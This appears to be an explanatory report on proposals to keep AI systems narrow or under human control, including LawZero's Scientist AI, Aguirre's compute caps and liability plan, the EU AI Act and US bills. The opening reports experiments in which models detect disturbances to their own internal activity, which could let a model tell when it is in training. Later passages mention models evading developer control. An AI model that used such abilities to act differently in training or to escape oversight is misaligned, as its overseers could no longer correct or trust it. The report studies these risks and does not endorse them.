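LawZero has so far published much more theory than evidence. The experiments on its research page test ordinary language models, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of several models at one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model that detects such disturbances might be able to tell when it is in training.

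By November 2026 LawZero had apparently not published any results from a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper leaves tests of the data relabelling, the caution of the predictions and the assumptions about language to future work. So it isn't yet clear whether a Predictor would be as accurate as a language model that costs the same to train. If it were much less accurate, most companies would have little reason to buy it, however safe it was.

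Money is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on a final product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. Under Bengio's 2025 plan, the guardrail could be an existing frontier model with some extra training. Such a guardrail might be useful, but it would lack the special training that is the main reason to trust a Predictor. Its early results would therefore be weak evidence of whether Scientist AI can stay free of goals.

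A guardrail business, like Boltz with its protein models, would earn more as agents spread. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that LawZero might eventually offer a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. It would then face customers who want a model that completes whole tasks for them. As a non-profit, LawZero may find it easier to refuse them, but it would still need money for computing.

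### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft already sells to those customers. Suleyman promised domain-specific systems with limited autonomy in November 2025, arguing that a series of focused systems would be easier to contain than one unlimited system. He also said that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee the safety of an AI that keeps improving itself.

The announcement describes aims but gives no technical method for restricting autonomy. The system's inputs and outputs depend on the product. Suleyman names medicine and clean energy as areas for the work, and both fit the promise reasonably well. His other example is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, support them emotionally and "get things done". Even if it behaved kindly, such a companion would be a general agent, because it would have to understand almost any subject and would need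 access to programs such as email and calendars to get things done.

The medical example is also less limited than it sounds. MAI-DxO runs on a general model, and Suleyman envisions medical AI doing "highly capable planning" in working hospitals as well as diagnosis. Microsoft could still keep the promise by selling a version that sends suggestions only to a doctor and has no connection to the hospital's ordering system.

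In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft code for the company's own MAI models. One of those models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, is advertised as "agentic" and built into GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code. Customers can run it in a loop without writing one, because Copilot's agent software already provides it. Good rules of conduct could make this agent safer, but they wouldn't remove its ability to act.

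## Laws and agreements that could hold the line

A law could bind both the customers who would strip out a model's safety check and the competitors who would take sales from a cautious developer. But inspectors need something they can measure, and it is hard to measure whether a system is narrow or whether it only gives advice.

### Five things a rule could measure

A rule could apply to a system based on the computing used to train it, its test results, its range of abilities, its freedom to act or what its maker sells it for. The table shows which of four systems each trigger would cover. The compute trigger is a European Union threshold of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer does).

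| Trigger | AlphaFold | Leading chatbot | The same model as a coding agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Expert-level results at its best task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sold for a purpose on a list of risky ones | No | Only if sold for one | Only if sold for one | Yes |

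Training compute is the easiest of these to check, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But developers can get around a compute limit by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by using more computing when the model runs. Training methods also improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for the same performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would in five years take

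10^27 / 2.5^5 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Training compute is also a poor guide to the breadth of a model's abilities. The genome model Evo 2 can't hold a conversation, but its training used roughly seven times as much compute as GPT-3's. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a letter of DNA, so the estimate is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

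Capability tests come closer to measuring what people worry about, but a rule based on them would cover AlphaFold too unless it listed particular dangerous skills. The tests also show only the capabilities that testers manage to elicit. A developer could pass the test with the bare model, and a customer could then add a scaffold that makes it much more capable.

A seller could try to avoid a rule about generality by instructing a general model to discuss only tax and calling it a tax program. To detect this, an inspector would have to test the program on other subjects, such as chemistry and poetry. Somebody could also make a general system by connecting many narrow programs that each pass inspection.

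Autonomy is the only trigger in the table that separates the chatbot from the coding agent, but a developer could avoid it by selling a model without a loop and letting customers write their own. Keep the Future Human addresses this in its appendices by counting a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without much human oversight. The appendices list GPT-4 as not autonomous, although a programmer had put it in a loop called Auto-GPT within about two weeks of its release. Auto-GPT worked badly, but today's models do well in such loops, so nearly every leading general model would count as autonomous under this definition, even if sold only as a chatbot. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

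Regulating a product according to its intended purpose works well when customers pay for a specific claim, as hospitals do when they buy a diagnostic program. But the developer of a general assistant can avoid such regulation by claiming very little about what the product is for.

A rule meant to restrain general agents without burdening AlphaFold has to consider generality and autonomy together. Compute can help as an easy first filter.

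### Aguirre's limits on computing

Aguirre's plan combines several triggers, so that the strictest rules fall on systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. It has four parts:

1. Companies report the computing behind any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. The total for a small model trained on a larger one's answers includes the larger model's training.
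2. Governments ban models above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use.
3. Developers of systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous pay for the harm those systems do, even if nobody was careless.
4. A regulator licenses systems, with stricter conditions for those that combine more of the three properties.

The chips would help to enforce the limits. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which could shut it down by withholding permission. The governor could also check roughly where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

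No system had reached the proposed cap when Aguirre published it in March 2025, though developers may have passed it since. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. It could lift the pause if those countries refused to take part.

Below the cap, requirements depend on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. In this table, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

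| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A spam filter | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, a program that learned several kinds of game | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | A highly capable general agent | Approval of a safety plan | Guarantees of control, including an off switch that nobody can remove |

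Aguirre acknowledges that some narrow systems can be dangerous in their own right. An expert virology program, for example, should probably face stricter rules than its place in the table suggests, even if it only answers questions.

### Who pays when an agent calls a narrow model

Aguirre would apply strict liability and joint and several liability to systems with all three properties. Strict liability removes the ordinary requirement that a victim prove somebody was careless. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any responsible company, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. A developer could return to the ordinary fault-based rules by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

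Suppose a company uses a general agent to run a dam. The agent calls a narrow rainfall model, which underestimates a storm, so the agent keeps too much water behind the dam. It then has to open the gates, and the flood does $90 million of damage to a village. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Under fault-based rules, the villagers might prove only that the dam company ignored a warning. If the court assigned the company 30% of the blame and made it pay only that share, they would get $27 million. Under Aguirre's rules, the agent's developer would owe them the full $90 million, however careful it had been. It could try to recover $27 million from the dam company. If that company was bankrupt, the developer would bear the loss instead of the village. The rainfall model's developer would pay only if it had been careless, for instance by hiding that its model underestimates extreme storms.

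The rule could also change what the dam company buys. If such a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the agent's developer has to charge about $90,000 more a year to cover it. A version that only advises might avoid the surcharge. If the company could pay an engineer $60,000 a year to approve each release of water, keeping a person in charge would be cheaper.

This works only if the advisory version counts as passive. Aguirre defines a passive system as one that is very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". A general model would probably not qualify, because the dam company could run it in a loop. A regulator could make an exception for developers that run the model on their own servers and block automated requests.

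The plan also leaves the rainfall developer's liability somewhat unclear. If a court looked at the combined system, it would find it neither narrow nor passive, and might make the developer pay $90 million over a forecast it had sold for a dollar. Developers of narrow models would then have good reason to refuse agents as customers. If the court looked at the rainfall model separately, it would protect the developer but give it no reason to care who used the forecasts. A sensible compromise would protect the developer unless it knew that an agent would act on its forecasts without any check.

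The EU is about to adopt part of this approach. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive will cover software, including AI. People harmed by a defective program won't have to prove carelessness, and companies responsible for the same damage will be jointly liable. But the directive treats narrow and general systems alike, so it doesn't reward developers for keeping a system narrow.

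### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act imposes most of its duties on systems with particular purposes. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as sorting job applications, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but none of the bans concerns autonomy or generality as such.

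According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the *AI Act*'s rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline for the Act gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
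| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

A provider defines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to keep a general assistant outside the high-risk rules by saying very little about its purpose. A system presented as useful for almost anything would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted it.

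The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar for providers of general-purpose AI. It could encourage them to make narrower promises without necessarily building narrower models. The guidelines wouldn't be binding even in final form. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also warns that the intended purpose of general and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't generally require a human in the loop to approve each action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must also match the system's autonomy. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border agencies may be exempt.

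Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Awareness may not help much, judging by the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the draft guidelines, a system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision, because its purpose stays the same. But under the Act, a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but not if it ranks the applicants.

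General-purpose models have separate rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Specialised models for jobs such as weather forecasting are exempt, and Evo 2 should be too. Above 10^25 FLOP, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but may still make the model as general and autonomous as the provider likes.

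A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Putting the model in an agent scaffold uses no training compute, so this test doesn't cover the easiest way to make a model more autonomous.

The European Commission's *Article 25* closes part of the gap. Under it, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. If a bank turns a general chatbot into a program that decides on loans, the bank takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But the rule doesn't apply to a company that turns the same chatbot into an agent that writes and runs ordinary software, because that purpose isn't listed as high-risk.

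The EU's high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the amendment included protecting Europe's competitiveness, and argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Besides commercial pressure, late technical standards contributed to the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the standards companies need, and had published only one by October.

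### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a protein model would be exempt at any size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a major cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. They therefore have to consider the dangers of autonomy, but the law doesn't limit how autonomous the models they sell can be.

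New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped this ban when they amended the act.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals that Congress was considering in early December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

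As Transformer describes them, none of the proposals caps a model's autonomy or generality. The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most to encourage advisory products, because a model that only gives advice has fewer ways to harm third parties through its own actions. A regulator with the power to block models could also refuse one for being too autonomous, but none of the proposals, as described, would require it to.

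### Treaties that would spare narrow systems

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement welcomed AI tools that improve health and prosperity, but didn't explain how to distinguish them from what it would ban. *A Narrow Path*, a longer proposal that Aguirre also supports, would put all frontier AI development under one international organisation. He thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

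The most detailed draft agreement is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to register the hardware and allow monitoring.

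The limit on unmonitored chips is low because patient cheats could otherwise train a large model slowly. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. Sixteen chips would therefore take

10^24 / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned level. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let people do more below the limit.

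The coalition's technical body could approve larger training runs in fields it considered safe, such as driverless cars and medical technology. AlphaFold is small enough to need no exemption, but Evo 2 would have needed one. Narrow systems of that size would therefore depend on officials' judgement about each field, and they might hesitate over a genome model because people could misuse it. The agreement would also do little to make existing agents less autonomous, since it aims to preserve access to current AI applications that its drafters consider safe.

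### Why airliners still have two pilots

The United States and Europe require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft, although an autopilot does most of the flying on a typical trip. This rule about human control has survived decades of commercial pressure.

Pilots are expensive, and a long flight may need three so that they can take turns to rest. Airbus and other companies have explored having only two on some of these flights, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and published in June 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, there wasn't enough evidence that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot could fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch mistakes. A colleague who had just woken up might not think clearly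 in an emergency.

Several conditions helped the rule survive. Inspectors can check compliance by counting pilots. A few manufacturers and one regulator decide what European airlines may fly, and the rule binds every airline, so none can undercut the others by dropping a pilot. Crashes are deadly and public, and pilots' unions campaign hard against smaller crews. The regulator also put the burden of proof on supporters of the change, who had to show that a lone pilot was safe enough.

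The rule doesn't guarantee that crews won't shrink. Many airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots until the 1980s. New cockpits then automated much of the engineer's work, and a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new aircraft safely.

A similar rule for AI could require a qualified engineer to be on duty whenever an agent runs a dam. Inspectors could easily check that the engineer was present, but not that they were paying attention. Airlines partly address this by giving pilots real work on every flight and testing them regularly in simulators. A dam company could test its engineer by occasionally having the agent propose a dangerous release of water, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

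### Cheating, rivals and lost benefits

Computing limits are probably enforceable for now, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Enforcement may become harder as China builds up its own chip industry and smaller clusters become more powerful. Aguirre acknowledges that limits would then cover more and more ordinary hardware, and that people would object to the surveillance.

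Limits on autonomy have no similar bottleneck, since anyone with a model's weights can write a loop that runs it as an agent. Regulators would find it easier to supervise places where agents affect the world, such as banks, hospitals and power stations, which already have inspectors.

Vague definitions would cause fewer problems if developers had the burden of proof, as aircraft makers do. Aguirre would require developers to make a safety case for a narrow or passive system before it could qualify for lighter rules. In doubtful cases, the stricter rules would apply. However, a small company with a harmless product might not be able to afford the paperwork.

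A country that holds back could also lose to one that doesn't, as companies can in the race model. Aguirre replies that neither the United States nor China would gain from winning, because neither could control a superintelligence. Each would therefore have its own reason to stop, and verification would reassure it that the other had stopped too. The argument works only if both governments believe the premise, because a government that expects to control the system has a strong reason to cheat.

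In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI resembles earlier technologies. They prefer resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. Restrictions that leave powerful AI in a few hands could create single points of failure. That risk is much greater under *A Narrow Path*, with its one international developer, than under a liability rule that leaves thousands of companies free to build narrow products.

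Restrictions would also deprive people of some benefits of general AI. Aguirre argues that tools in the hands of human experts could deliver nearly everything people want from it. He accepts that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". He also thinks it is safer to err by waiting, because people could still build general systems once they knew how to control them.

That drawback looks larger after the mathematical proofs and protein designs of 2026. A delay of a few years matters more for drugs than for proofs, because some patients can't wait that long.
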